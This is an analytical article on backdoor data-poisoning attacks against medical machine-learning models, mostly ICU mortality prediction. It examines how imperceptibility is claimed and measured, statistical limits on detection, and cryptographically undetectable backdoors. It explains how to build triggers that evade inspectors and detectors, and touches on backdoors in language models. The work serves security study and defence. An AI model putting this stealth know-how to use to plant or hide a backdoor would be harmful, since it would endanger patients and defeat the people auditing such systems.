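# Imperceptibility of poisoned data in backdoor attacks on medical machine learning

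## What is a backdoor in a clinical prediction model, and who could notice it?

In a backdoor attack on a machine-learning model, an attacker alters a small share of the training records so that they all carry the same pattern, and usually attaches a false answer to each. The model then behaves normally on ordinary input but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. This hidden rule is the backdoor, and the pattern is the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration in which a yellow sticker made a traffic-sign model classify stop signs as speed-limit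 signs.

Models that learn from hospital records are open to the same manipulation. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it on models that predict death in intensive care, and described the altered records as hard to detect. How hard they are to detect depends on who is checking and what information that person has. Anyone who looks at the photograph can see a sticker on a road sign, but a change of two beats per minute in a column of heart rates is harder to notice, and few people read such columns from top to bottom.

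### One record, from the training file to the ward

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public research database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) turned part of it into a standard test in which a model uses the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. Their data set holds 21,139 stays, of which 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. They used 17,903 stays for training and kept 3,236 for the final test.

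Each stay becomes a table of 17 variables by 48 hourly bins, or 816 cells. Twelve of the variables are continuous: heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, the fraction of oxygen in inhaled air, systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, glucose, pH, height and weight. The other five are graded scores, namely capillary refill and four entries from the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside measure of consciousness. Most cells are empty (about 57%, according to Joe and colleagues) because clinicians don't measure variables such as pH every hour. Before training a neural network, the benchmark's software fills each gap with the last earlier reading or, if there is none, a preset normal value such as a heart rate of 86. It also keeps a missingness mask, a table of zeros and ones that marks which values are real measurements.

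Suppose one stay in the training file belongs to a patient who went home alive. An attacker who can edit the file shifts the measured values slightly, some up and some down, and changes the outcome from survival to death. The attacker then makes the same changes to the records of several hundred other survivors, and all of the altered records are called poisoned records.

Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The poisoned records look clinically like survivors but are labelled as deaths. The pattern they share predicts that label far better than the ordinary signs of illness do, so the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of death. The developer checks the model on the 3,236 test stays, none of which contains the pattern, and finds it about as accurate as expected. After the hospital starts using the model, somebody adds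 the pattern to a recovering patient's record, making it a triggered record, and the model predicts death.

*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks that cause false alarms, where the model reports a likely survivor as dying, and missed detections, where it reports a dying patient as a likely survivor. A false alarm wastes an intensive-care team's attention, while a missed detection could delay treatment for someone who needs it.

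The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker poisoned. The highest rate in the 2021 experiments was 5%, or about 895 of the 17,903 training stays. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that an attack's success depends more on the absolute number of poisoned samples, often between 100 and 500, than on their share of the data.

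The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = triggered records that the model assigns to the target class ÷ all triggered records

The count should include only records whose true label is not the target class, since predicting death for a patient who died is correct and doesn't show that the attack worked. About 11.5% of the test stays ended in death, which leaves about 2,860 survivors. If the model predicts death for 2,780 of them when the trigger is added, the attack success rate is 97%, the average that Joe and colleagues reported in 2021. The formula does not subtract survivors whom a clean model would have flagged anyway, so readers also need the false-alarm rate without the trigger.

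Clean-data performance is how well the backdoored model does on records without the trigger. The benchmark's main measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### How it differs from other attacks

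| Attack | Training data altered | Input altered in use | Accuracy on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (indiscriminate) poisoning | Yes | No | Falls |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | Nearly unchanged |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | Nearly unchanged |
| Adversarial example | No | Yes | Unchanged |

Ordinary poisoning is meant to make the model less accurate for all patients. An attacker might randomly swap the recorded outcomes of many patients, so that the model learns to distinguish poorly between those who will live and those who will die. Vassilev and colleagues note that monitoring standard performance metrics usually exposes this kind of attack, because it worsens those metrics. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one or a few cases before training and causes the model to get those wrong, without using a trigger. A backdoor can affect more cases, since it works on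 any record to which somebody later adds the trigger.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a small change to one input that alters a finished model's prediction, without interfering in the model's training. As Joe and colleagues point out, that search can take many rounds of computation and sometimes full access to the model's parameters, whereas someone using a backdoor only adds a pattern prepared in advance. However, a backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the record in use. Unlike an adversarial example, it also leaves altered training data that others may examine for years, which gives them a chance to detect it.

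A backdoor attacker needs access to both a model's training data and its input, and it is less obvious who would have both than attack papers sometimes suggest. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on health-care AI, sorts possible attackers by what they can access. Clinicians and nurses can usually control a model's input but not its training. A company that trains models for hospitals may control the training data. Patients can influence the data they supply, for instance in telemedicine. Outside criminals normally have neither kind of access and would have to break in. A working backdoor therefore requires either an unusually well-placed insider or some cooperation between people with different access.

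### Experiments and real cases

The backdoors in this literature are experiments. Researchers poison a copy of a research data set, train their own models on it and add triggers to held-out records, and no patient's care depends on the outcome. Few studies address disease risk prediction. About 2% of the security studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed dealt with it, compared with 41% for image diagnosis.

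Abtahi and colleagues describe eight ways poisoning could reach a hospital, and say that these are threat models, "not documented incidents". Their estimate that detection would commonly take six to twelve months is based on expert judgement rather than measurement. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said they were not suggesting that this is currently happening in health care. INSS (2026), a memorandum on data poisoning from an Israeli security institute, includes only one health-care example among its prominent real-world cases, a 2018 research study on the blood thinner warfarin.

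A search of public sources found no confirmed backdoor in a working clinical model. This does not show that none exists, since people would have little reason to report a backdoor that worked as intended. Other attacks on machine learning are better documented. Cinà and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive language from its users, as a real case of poisoning. As an example of attempts to deceive a model already in use, Vassilev and colleagues cite more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020.

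### Who has a chance to notice

The people who enter data see the patient, so a nurse who has just read a blood pressure of 118 knows what the chart should show. But the nurse knows only a few values at one moment, and will probably never see the training file that the reading is copied into. Staff could also insert false data themselves as part of their normal duties, and Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators among those able to do so. If false data is entered at the bedside, every later copy will contain the same error.

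The data curator, who assembles the training file, sees all the records together with their labels, but routinely looks for problems other than poisoning. To build the mortality data, for example, Harutyunyan and colleagues discarded 45 million events that they could not reliably match to an intensive-care stay, and merged eight codes for body weight, recorded in kilograms, ounces and pounds. A heart rate shifted from 86 to 88 would pass such checks because its identifier and unit are valid.

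Abtahi and colleagues claim that adversarially crafted samples pass all standard quality checks, which seems too pessimistic for attacks that change labels. The benchmark derives its label by comparing the date of death with the admission and discharge times, so a survivor relabelled as a death contradicts the source tables. Relabelling 895 survivors would also raise the share of deaths in the training stays from about 13.5% to about 18.5%. A curator who still has the source tables could catch either discrepancy without seeing the trigger. An attacker can avoid both by leaving the labels correct, but Vassilev and colleagues note that such "clean-label" attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

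The model developer may receive the file ready-made and take its labels on trust. The developer also has the model, including its response to every training record, and a set of test scores. These scores offer less protection than they appear to. Developers commonly hold back part of the training file to check progress (the benchmark reserves 15% of the training patients for this), and if the poisoning extends across the whole file, the reserved part also contains triggers and false labels. A backdoored model will score well on those records because it has learned to link the triggers to the false labels.

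In practice, an outside auditor sees only what the contract and the law allow, which may be the model without its training data, or the data without permission to link records across patients. Abtahi and colleagues argue that many institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records for fear of breaching privacy rules, although both US and European law leave room for legitimate security work. An auditor can detect tampering much more easily when a trusted original exists. Anyone with access to the official MIMIC-III release could rebuild the benchmark and compare it with a suspect copy cell by cell, which would reveal even the smallest alteration. A hospital's own data has no public original, so the auditor would need the source system, or at least a clean reference set of comparable data known to be free of poison.

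All the observers so far can attempt training-time detection, which is the search for poisoned records or their effects before the model goes into use. The last observer, the clinician or program that receives a single record once the model is running, can attempt only test-time detection. This observer can't look for a pattern repeated across similar records or compare the prediction with a known outcome. A clinician can also see the patient, and may well doubt a prediction of death for someone who is sitting up and eating breakfast. A clinician won't check all 816 cells of every record, but a program can, although it has only the numbers.

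### Why papers report imperceptibility

An attack has to get past several of these observers, and the results usually reported correspond roughly to different ones. Performance on clean data approximates the developer's test. Cinà and colleagues note that when an outside company trains the model, the attacker must keep accuracy high or the customer will reject the model at validation. Imperceptibility concerns whether people and programs that inspect the records would notice the poisoning. The attack success rate measures whether the backdoor works.

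A success rate of 97% means little unless we also know how visible the attacker's changes were. An attacker could put an enormous trigger in half the training file and succeed nearly every time, but a curator who opened the file would throw it out. Joe and colleagues found in 2021 that success rose with both the strength of the trigger and the poisoning rate. Increasing either also gives an observer more to find.

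In their 2022 study, Joe and colleagues evaluate efficacy and stealthiness. They assess stealthiness by two separate criteria, whether altered data resemble clean data and whether the model still performs well on clean records. Good performance on clean records may keep a developer from growing suspicious, but it is no evidence of what a curator would see in the training file. The attack is meant to evade "manual inspectors", though no inspector took part in the study. Joe and colleagues measure resemblance with a similarity score between missingness masks, while the 2021 paper relies mainly on plotted examples and a bound on the size of the trigger, so even these two closely related claims of imperceptibility are not measured on the same scale.

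## What would it mean for poisoned data to be indistinguishable from clean data?

Papers on backdoors use words such as "imperceptible", "stealthy" and "hard to detect" to make at least five different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Claim | What the observer compares | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The altered record looks like its own original | One record before and after the change | The untouched original |
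| The altered record looks like some real patient's record | One record with ordinary records | Clinical experience or a clean reference set |
| The poisoned set matches a clean set | Averages, counts and correlations across many records | A clean reference set |
| The model behaves normally on clean data | The model's scores with those of a clean model | Clean test records |
| A named detector fails | The detector's warnings with the truth | A list of the records that the attacker altered |

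A single paper can use several of these meanings. Joe and colleagues support their claim that the attack is hard to detect with their plotted examples, statistical similarity to the original data, and nearly unchanged scores on clean records. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses "imperceptibility" only for unchanged performance on clean inputs. It illustrates a backdoor with a red square pasted onto photographs. Anyone can see the square, but it is imperceptible by this definition as long as the model still scores well on ordinary photographs.

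Comparing a record with its original is the strictest of these tests. It exposes even a change of two beats per minute, which would look ordinary on its own, but few curators have a trusted original to compare with. Image researchers still rely on such comparisons. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) list ten common measures of how much a trigger changes an image, and use them to compare each image with its unaltered copy. A low score means that the change is small, but someone without the copy might still notice it.

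A record can also stay very close to its original and still look wrong. If a patient's charted height fluctuates by three millimetres from hour to hour, every value is nearly correct, but no adult's height changes like that. Similarly, a hundred records may each look ordinary but share an odd pattern at the same hours, which only a comparison across records can reveal. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) poison a training set by changing only its labels, so every image is identical to its original.

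If one detector fails to find poisoned data, that is only weak evidence that the data is indistinguishable from clean data, since another detector may succeed. Tajalli and colleagues make this point and add that in some attacks the trigger in the training data is weaker than the one the attacker uses later. A claim about poisoned training records may therefore not hold for records that carry the later trigger.

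### Measuring the difference

To compare these claims, we need a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. Suppose we toss a fair coin and give an observer a clean record for heads or a triggered record for tails. The observer has to guess which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the observer's advantage is the amount by which their accuracy exceeds that.

A yes-or-no check on a record, such as whether the glucose reading at hour 10 is above 200, may give a "yes" for different shares of the clean and triggered records. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these two shares that any possible check can produce. It is 0 if clean and triggered records follow exactly the same distribution, and 1 if some check separates them perfectly.

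If 10% of clean records and 40% of triggered records have the high glucose reading, the distance is at least 0.3. An observer who guesses "triggered" whenever the reading is high will be right about 40% of the triggered records and 90% of the clean ones, or 65% overall. The general rule, which Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, state in terms of errors, is:

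best possible success rate = 1/2 + (total variation distance ÷ 2)

No observer can beat this rate, however clever the method.

### Why an effective trigger must leave a difference

The backdoored model either predicts death for a record or doesn't, so it works as a yes-or-no check and gives a simple lower limit on the distance between poisoned and clean data.

Consider only patients who survived, and suppose the attacker wants the model to predict death. The model then answers "yes" for triggered records at the attack success rate and for clean records at its false-alarm rate. The total variation distance can't be smaller than the difference between these two rates:

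total variation distance ≥ attack success rate − false-alarm rate

If the model behind the 97% that Joe and colleagues reported also raises a false alarm for 10% of clean survivors (a rate assumed for illustration), the distance between clean and triggered survivors is at least 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87. The best observer in the coin-toss game would then be right at least 93.5% of the time, since another check might do better than the model.

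Restricting the clean group to survivors matters because otherwise part of the measured difference would be between patients who died and patients who survived, which has nothing to do with the trigger.

The inequality also limits how successful a hard-to-detect attack can be. If an attacker wanted the best observer to be right no more than 55% of the time, the distance could not exceed 0.10. With the same 10% of false alarms, the attack success rate could then be at most 20%. Strict indistinguishability would require a distance of 0, so adding the trigger would not change how often the model predicts death, and there would be no backdoor.

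One might hope to rescue strict indistinguishability for the training file, for example by using a weaker trigger there. This fails as well. If poisoned and clean training files followed exactly the same distribution, training on them would produce the same range of models, and the poisoned file would be no more likely than the clean one to produce a backdoor. Small differences between records also add up over a whole file. Pichler and colleagues consider an observer who knows exactly how clean and poisoned records are distributed, and they show that this observer's error rate on a training file is at least:

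1/2 − (number of poisoned records × distance per record ÷ 2)

The 2021 experiments used 895 poisoned records. With that many, this formula guarantees that such an observer is right at most 55% of the time only if the distance per record is below about 0.00011, which is far smaller than a distance of 0.87.

An effective trigger is always distinguishable by some observer, so calling it imperceptible makes little sense without saying to whom. A testable claim would be, for example, that intensive-care nurses who see a single record for one minute correctly judge whether it was altered no more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

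### Why a hospital can't simply use this check

The model's own prediction doesn't solve the detection problem, because the calculation also uses the patient's true outcome and the trigger, and a real observer usually has neither.

A doctor who sees a prediction of death doesn't yet know whether the patient will survive. The odds also differ greatly from those in the coin-toss game, where half of the records carry the trigger. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 surviving patients have triggered records. The model would raise false alarms for nine or ten of them and for about 999 of the other 9,990. Triggered records would therefore account for fewer than 1% of the false alarms, which would be mixed with correct alarms for dying patients.

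The developer, by contrast, has test records with known outcomes, but none of them carries the trigger, so the developer can calculate the false-alarm rate but not the attack success rate. The inequality shows that a good check exists, but it doesn't help anyone who lacks the trigger find that check.

Pichler and colleagues rank observers by what they know. The weakest has the trained model and some clean records. The next also has the training file, and a stronger one also knows the exact distribution of clean data. Only an observer who also knows the distribution of poisoned records can reach the best possible success rate. For the others, if records can take infinitely many values, any detector designed without knowledge of the attack does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. This holds even when clean and poisoned records are almost perfectly separable.

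For finite data, Pichler and colleagues calculate how many training records a universal detector would need to keep its error rate at 10%. For a small heart-disease table with about 30 trillion possible records, it would need at least 100,000. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the number has more than 900 digits. The intensive-care tables have 816 cells, and even if each cell could take only ten values, the same formula would give a number with more than 400 digits.

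These figures describe the worst case over every possible kind of clean data. Physiology limits the values that real blood pressures take, so detecting poisoned data can be easier in practice than the figures suggest. A detector can also make assumptions about the data or the attack, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific settings. They object to detectors that are meant to work on any data and against any attack.

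Khaddaj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with photographs. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to label it "cat". They also found a trigger of this kind in the unmodified collection, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model label it "tennis ball". Without some assumption about what natural data look like, an observer can't tell which of these patterns an attacker planted.

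Ordinary features of medical images can serve as backdoor triggers. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) took 335 skin photographs with pen marks on them, of which 294 showed benign lesions, and labelled them all malignant. They report an attack success rate of 96%. The marks are real, and clinicians make them for their own reasons, so a dermatologist who looked through the photographs would see every trigger and probably suspect nothing, though the false diagnoses might give the attack away. Such a trigger is perceptible, but it could well get past a careful human inspector.

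### When the eye and the statistics disagree

Nikulins and colleagues also tested a trigger at the other extreme. Brain MRI slices have a black background, where the pixel value is 0. They took slices that showed no tumour, changed every black pixel from 0 to 1, and labelled the slices as tumours. After they poisoned 10% of the data this way, the trigger worked on all 150 test images with three types of neural network.

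Nikulins and colleagues call this trigger invisible. They report no test with viewers, but the claim is plausible because the change is only one step away from black on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. A program that counts pixel values would detect it immediately, since a large share of the 50,176 pixels in a clean slice are exactly 0, while practically none are in a poisoned slice. They did not report such a count, but the result follows from how they made the trigger. They point out that rescaling the brightness, a common preparation step, can erase the trigger by accident.

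By any measure of size, the change to the slice is about as small as a change can be. But the total variation distance between clean and triggered slices is close to 1, because checking whether a slice has a black background of zeros separates them almost perfectly. A paper that reports only the size of a trigger therefore has not measured how detectable it is.

The disagreement can also run the other way. Nikulins and colleagues tried a third trigger that slightly warps the image by shifting pixels according to a smooth random pattern (Perlin noise). They describe it as more noticeable to people than the black-pixel change, but software that highlights the pixels behind a prediction revealed it less clearly. Elsewhere, the same paper lists the warping among the invisible triggers, which shows how loosely authors use the word. Even measures of the same kind can conflict. Tajalli and colleagues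 found that a small bright patch counts as a minor change when measured by the total change over all pixels, but as a major one when measured by the pixel that changed most.

### Where small triggers work

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) explains why the black-pixel trigger works. It analyses attacks in which the attacker adds the same change to each chosen record and gives that record the target label. An attack counts as successful if the poisoned model does about as well on both clean and triggered inputs as a clean model does on clean inputs. Success depends on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data.

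A trigger's direction is the combination of values it changes. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a trigger of a given size, the most effective direction is the one in which clean data thin out fastest. If the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, this is the direction in which they vary least. A small shift in a direction where patients hardly differ moves the altered records away from the clean ones, so the model can learn a separate rule for them without changing its predictions for other patients. If the shift is instead in a direction where patients differ widely, the altered records stay among the clean ones, and their false labels conflict with correct ones.

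For example, mean blood pressure usually lies about a third of the way from the diastolic to the systolic value, so a patient with a pressure of 120 over 80 should have a mean of about 93. A mean of 99 is ordinary by itself, as are the other two values, but the combination is unusual. A reader who checks one column at a time would miss it, but a program that models how the three values normally vary together could detect it.

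The required trigger size depends on how much the clean data vary. For Gaussian data, the smallest successful trigger grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training records, so going from 1,000 records to the benchmark's 17,903 raises it by only about a fifth. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, as in the black background of an MRI slice, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed.

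Wang and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation, poisoning 20 of 100 training points. The two classes lay side by side, with a variance of 3 along the line between them and 0.5 across it. The model most often gave the attacker's intended output on triggered inputs when the trigger pointed across the line. In experiments on small colour photographs, three recent attacks designed to be hard to notice also made relatively larger changes than a simple patch did where the images varied least.

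The theory assumes one fixed change for all records and a poisoning rate that doesn't shrink towards zero as the data grow, and it gives rates of growth rather than a threshold that an auditor could apply to a particular file. But its main conclusion, that an attack works because poisoned records are well separated from clean ones in the probabilistic sense, fits the inequality above, even if the separation is too small to see. The theory also suggests that an attacker who keeps the trigger small is likely to put it where clean data barely vary, which is where a program that measures each change against normal variation is most sensitive. Joe and colleagues draw their triggers from the natural variation of each vital sign over time, which tends to put the changes where the values already move. Such a trigger should be harder to notice for its size, but by this theory it also has to be larger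 to be equally effective.

### Undetectable models are a different matter

Cryptographers have proved that undetectable backdoors exist, but the proofs are about models rather than poisoned data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer, such as a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions. The customer receives the finished model and tries to find out whether it contains a backdoor.

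One of their results applies to any model, provided the customer can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The company adds a hidden mechanism that treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Finding even one input on which the altered model and the original differ would amount to forging a signature. Like nearly all of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

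The other result is stronger but narrower. No efficient program can detect the backdoor, even if the customer can inspect every parameter of the model and all of the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of parameters comes from a random number generator. One version of the proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which concern high-dimensional grids, are hard to solve. Another assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph. Neither version covers the recurrent networks that researchers commonly train on intensive-care data.

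In this stronger result, the company trains on the customer's data as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers. No records are poisoned, so a curator could not find the backdoor even by checking every row of the training file. The proof therefore does not support a claim that altered records are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably fail to meet their standard, because existing methods can detect the statistical traces that poisoning leaves inside a model.

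The proofs are also consistent with the inequality. A triggered input still differs from ordinary inputs in a way that the backdoored model can compute, but the customer can't discover that difference from the model without the key or an example of a triggered input.

"Undetectable" in these proofs also means undetectable to observers with limited computing time. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) remove that limit for a class of deeper networks. They show that honest and backdoored models can be close in total variation distance, the same measure as before but applied to whole models instead of patient records. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would then have only a small advantage in telling the models apart. Their attacker, too, changes only the random numbers in the first layer and leaves the training data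 alone. The backdoor is unusual in that it lets its owner find very different inputs that give nearly the same output.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who controls only the training data cannot achieve the same degree of secrecy when the hidden rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too complex for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work. Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule. With simple rules, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and with rules designed to be unlearnable, both stayed at chance.

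The requirement for "equally many labelled examples" is difficult for a hospital to meet. Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing a rule from known examples of the trigger, which is a different task from discovering that a training file contains a trigger. A defender might get such examples by investigating an incident, but a curator who opens a new training file has none.

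## How were altered intensive-care values judged hard to detect?

In 2021 Joe and colleagues concluded that their trigger "is hard to detect at train or test time", both for the curator of the training data and for anyone who later sees a single triggered record. They knew of no earlier published backdoor attack on hospital records, so there was no accepted way to judge whether people would notice an altered record. They proposed their own measure, and much of their case for imperceptibility depends on it.

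### Why image measures fail for patient records

Researchers who alter images usually measure the change by combining the differences in all the pixel values, for example by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This works fairly well because every pixel uses the same scale. Hospital values use different scales, so a change of 0.3 is negligible for a systolic blood pressure of 118 but can lower a normal blood pH of 7.4 to 7.1, which is a medical emergency. Joe and colleagues call these measures "utterly inappropriate" for health records.

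Changes over time matter too, since height should stay constant during a stay while blood pressure can rise and fall. A common image trigger is white noise, in which each value changes at random and independently of its neighbours. In a patient's record, it would make the recorded height change from one hour to the next. On a poster about the work, Joe and colleagues also show that such noise puts entries of 1.5 and 2.5 in a column that codes female as 0 and male as 1.

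Empty cells also make changes harder to hide, because an attacker who fills one in creates a measurement that nobody took. Staff may weigh a patient once during a stay or not at all, so a full column of hourly weights would look odd whatever the numbers were.

In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), He, Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with adversarial examples. They applied one standard attack to a photograph of a sleeping koala and to a record from a diabetes data set. The change to the photograph is practically invisible, but anyone who compares the two versions of the record can see which values changed.

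### A trigger drawn from natural variation

Joe and colleagues therefore based their trigger on how each variable normally behaves over time. For each of the 17 variables, they calculated a covariance matrix, a 48-by-48 table with a row and a column for each hour. The diagonal entries measure how much patients differ at a given hour, and the others measure how closely the values at two different hours vary together. Height values at any two hours are almost perfectly correlated because a patient's height doesn't change, while blood pressure values are less closely correlated.

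They then drew one random 48-hour pattern for each variable from a bell-shaped distribution with that covariance. A height pattern drawn this way is nearly flat, while a blood-pressure pattern drifts up and down. The 17 patterns together form the trigger.

To generate the trigger, the researchers treated the five graded scores as whole numbers on a scale. They state that categories remain categories after poisoning, but they don't describe a rounding step. They left empty cells empty, so the trigger changes only about 350 of the 816 cells in an average record. The benchmark's software later copies each altered reading forward into the gaps that follow it, so the model receives more altered cells than the attacker changed.

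### What a distance of 2 means

Mahalanobis distance is the size of a change measured against the natural variation and correlation of the data. For a single value, it is the change divided by the standard deviation. If heart rates vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, a change of 5 beats has a distance of one third. For the 48 hourly values of one variable, the formula is:

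d(t) = √(tᵀ C⁻¹ t)

Here t is the list of 48 changes and C is the covariance matrix. Its inverse, C⁻¹, gives the most weight to changes in directions where patients hardly differ.

An example with two hours instead of 48 shows the effect. Suppose that heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm and a correlation of 0.999 between the two hours, and that systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg and a correlation of 0.7. (These figures are only for illustration.)

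| Change in hour 1 and hour 2 | Size by the image measure | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Height +3 cm, +3 cm | 4.2 | 0.30 |
| Height +3 cm, −3 cm | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| Systolic pressure +6, +6 mmHg | 8.5 | 0.33 |
| Systolic pressure +6, −6 mmHg | 8.5 | 0.77 |

The two height changes are equal in size by the image measure, and both are smaller than either change in pressure. The height that rises and then falls is by far the most unusual of the four changes by Mahalanobis distance, which is the same whether a hospital records weight in kilograms or pounds.

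Joe and colleagues rescaled the pattern for each variable so that its distance was at most 2. They call this small because a random draw of 48 independent, standardised values has an expected distance of 6.89, roughly the square root of 48. A draw from the variable's own distribution, without rescaling, has the same expected distance, so if the data are bell-shaped, a typical patient's 48-hour course also lies about 6.89 from the average course.

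The trigger is thus a typical difference between a patient and the average, reduced to about 29% of its size. For the heart rates above, it would usually change a reading by three or four beats per minute and seldom by more than nine. Two patients chosen at random differ by about 9.7 on the same scale, so the trigger changes a patient's heart rates by only about a fifth of that difference.

This suggests that the altered course of a single variable would usually lie well within the range of real patients, but it doesn't show that the change is undetectable. The figure of 6.89 combines variation in 48 independent directions. Along any one of them, including the direction of the trigger, patients have a standard deviation of only 1, and the trigger shifts them by 2. An observer who knew the trigger could ignore the other 47 directions. In the coin-toss game, that observer would be right about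 84% of the time from one fully measured variable, and more often from all 17. A curator doesn't know the trigger, but the same pattern recurs in every poisoned record, so a check of the whole file could combine evidence across records.

More than half of the cells are empty, and Joe and colleagues also don't explain whether they estimated the covariance from measured values alone or from the filled-in table. Filling gaps with old readings makes a variable look steadier than it is, so a distance of 2 could correspond to rather different changes depending on which they used.

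### How well the attack worked

The experiments used poisoning rates from 1% to 5% and trigger strengths from 0.5 to 2. Joe and colleagues tested three kinds of model: logistic regression, which adds up weighted values; a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network; and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the record hour by hour. They ran each setting five times, each time with a new trigger and a new random choice of survivors to poison.

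At strength 2, the attack generally succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered records. Attacks that caused missed detections instead of false alarms gave similar results. Success was higher when the attacker could alter the table after the software had filled in missing values, because the trigger then reached every cell. The researchers regard this version as hypothetical, since the attacker would have to know how the victim fills in missing values.

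The LSTM resisted the attack better than the other models. Joe and colleagues suspect that it relies mainly on the last of the 48 hours, so most of the trigger has little effect on it. The attack still reached 100% success with a stronger trigger and more poisoned records. Any claim about the trigger's visibility therefore has to refer to the strength needed for the attack to work on the given model. Joe and colleagues accounted for this by plotting altered records with triggers of strength 2, the largest they used.

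On clean test records, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was "more or less the same" for all three models at every poisoning rate.

### Pictures as evidence

Joe and colleagues say they evaluated both the "visual and statistical perceptibility" of poisoned data. Apart from the cap on Mahalanobis distance, their evidence is visual. They plot one patient's table before and after adding the trigger, both with gaps and with the gaps filled, and find no "conspicuous artifacts". An appendix repeats the comparison for other patients and for several triggers on the same patient.

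A side-by-side plot is a demanding test in one respect, because the reader can compare the altered record with the original. But the researchers judged these plots themselves, knowing which version was altered. They report no test with blinded readers and don't explain how they chose the examples. A plot of 816 cells shows a record's overall pattern well, but nobody can use it to check whether three scores add up to a fourth.

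The plots also show one record at a time, which is relevant only to the claim about test time. The claim about training time requires comparing a poisoned file with a clean one, which no plot does.

Another figure compares triggers generated from white noise, from a single covariance matrix for all variables and hours together, and from the 17 separate matrices. The rows that are steady in the original data remain steady only with the separate matrices. Joe and colleagues conclude that "a simple defense method" could easily detect the other two types, but they ran no such method on any of the three. They also don't give the sizes of the other two triggers, so a reader can't tell how much of the visible difference comes from the shape of the noise and how much from its size. On the poster, they magnified their own trigger ten times to show its pattern.

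Running a detector would have been feasible. *BadTime* (2025), a study of backdoors in forecasting models, trained two anomaly detectors on clean data and scored them by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. On three data sets, the detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.80 at separating an earlier attack's poisoned series from clean data, but close to chance on *BadTime*'s own triggered inputs. Its trigger starts from real segments of the data, with limits on range and smoothness. The data were not clinical records, but the result makes it plausible that a trigger modelled on natural variation, like that of Joe and colleagues, would also get past a general-purpose detector.

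### Relations between variables

Joe and colleagues write that clinical variables depend on each other "over time and across variables", and that a plausible trigger has to preserve both kinds of dependence. Their method preserves only dependence over time, because they drew the pattern for each variable independently. The single large matrix could in principle have captured both, but it has 333,336 distinct entries, compared with 1,176 for each of the small ones, and they warn that estimates of so many entries can be unreliable.

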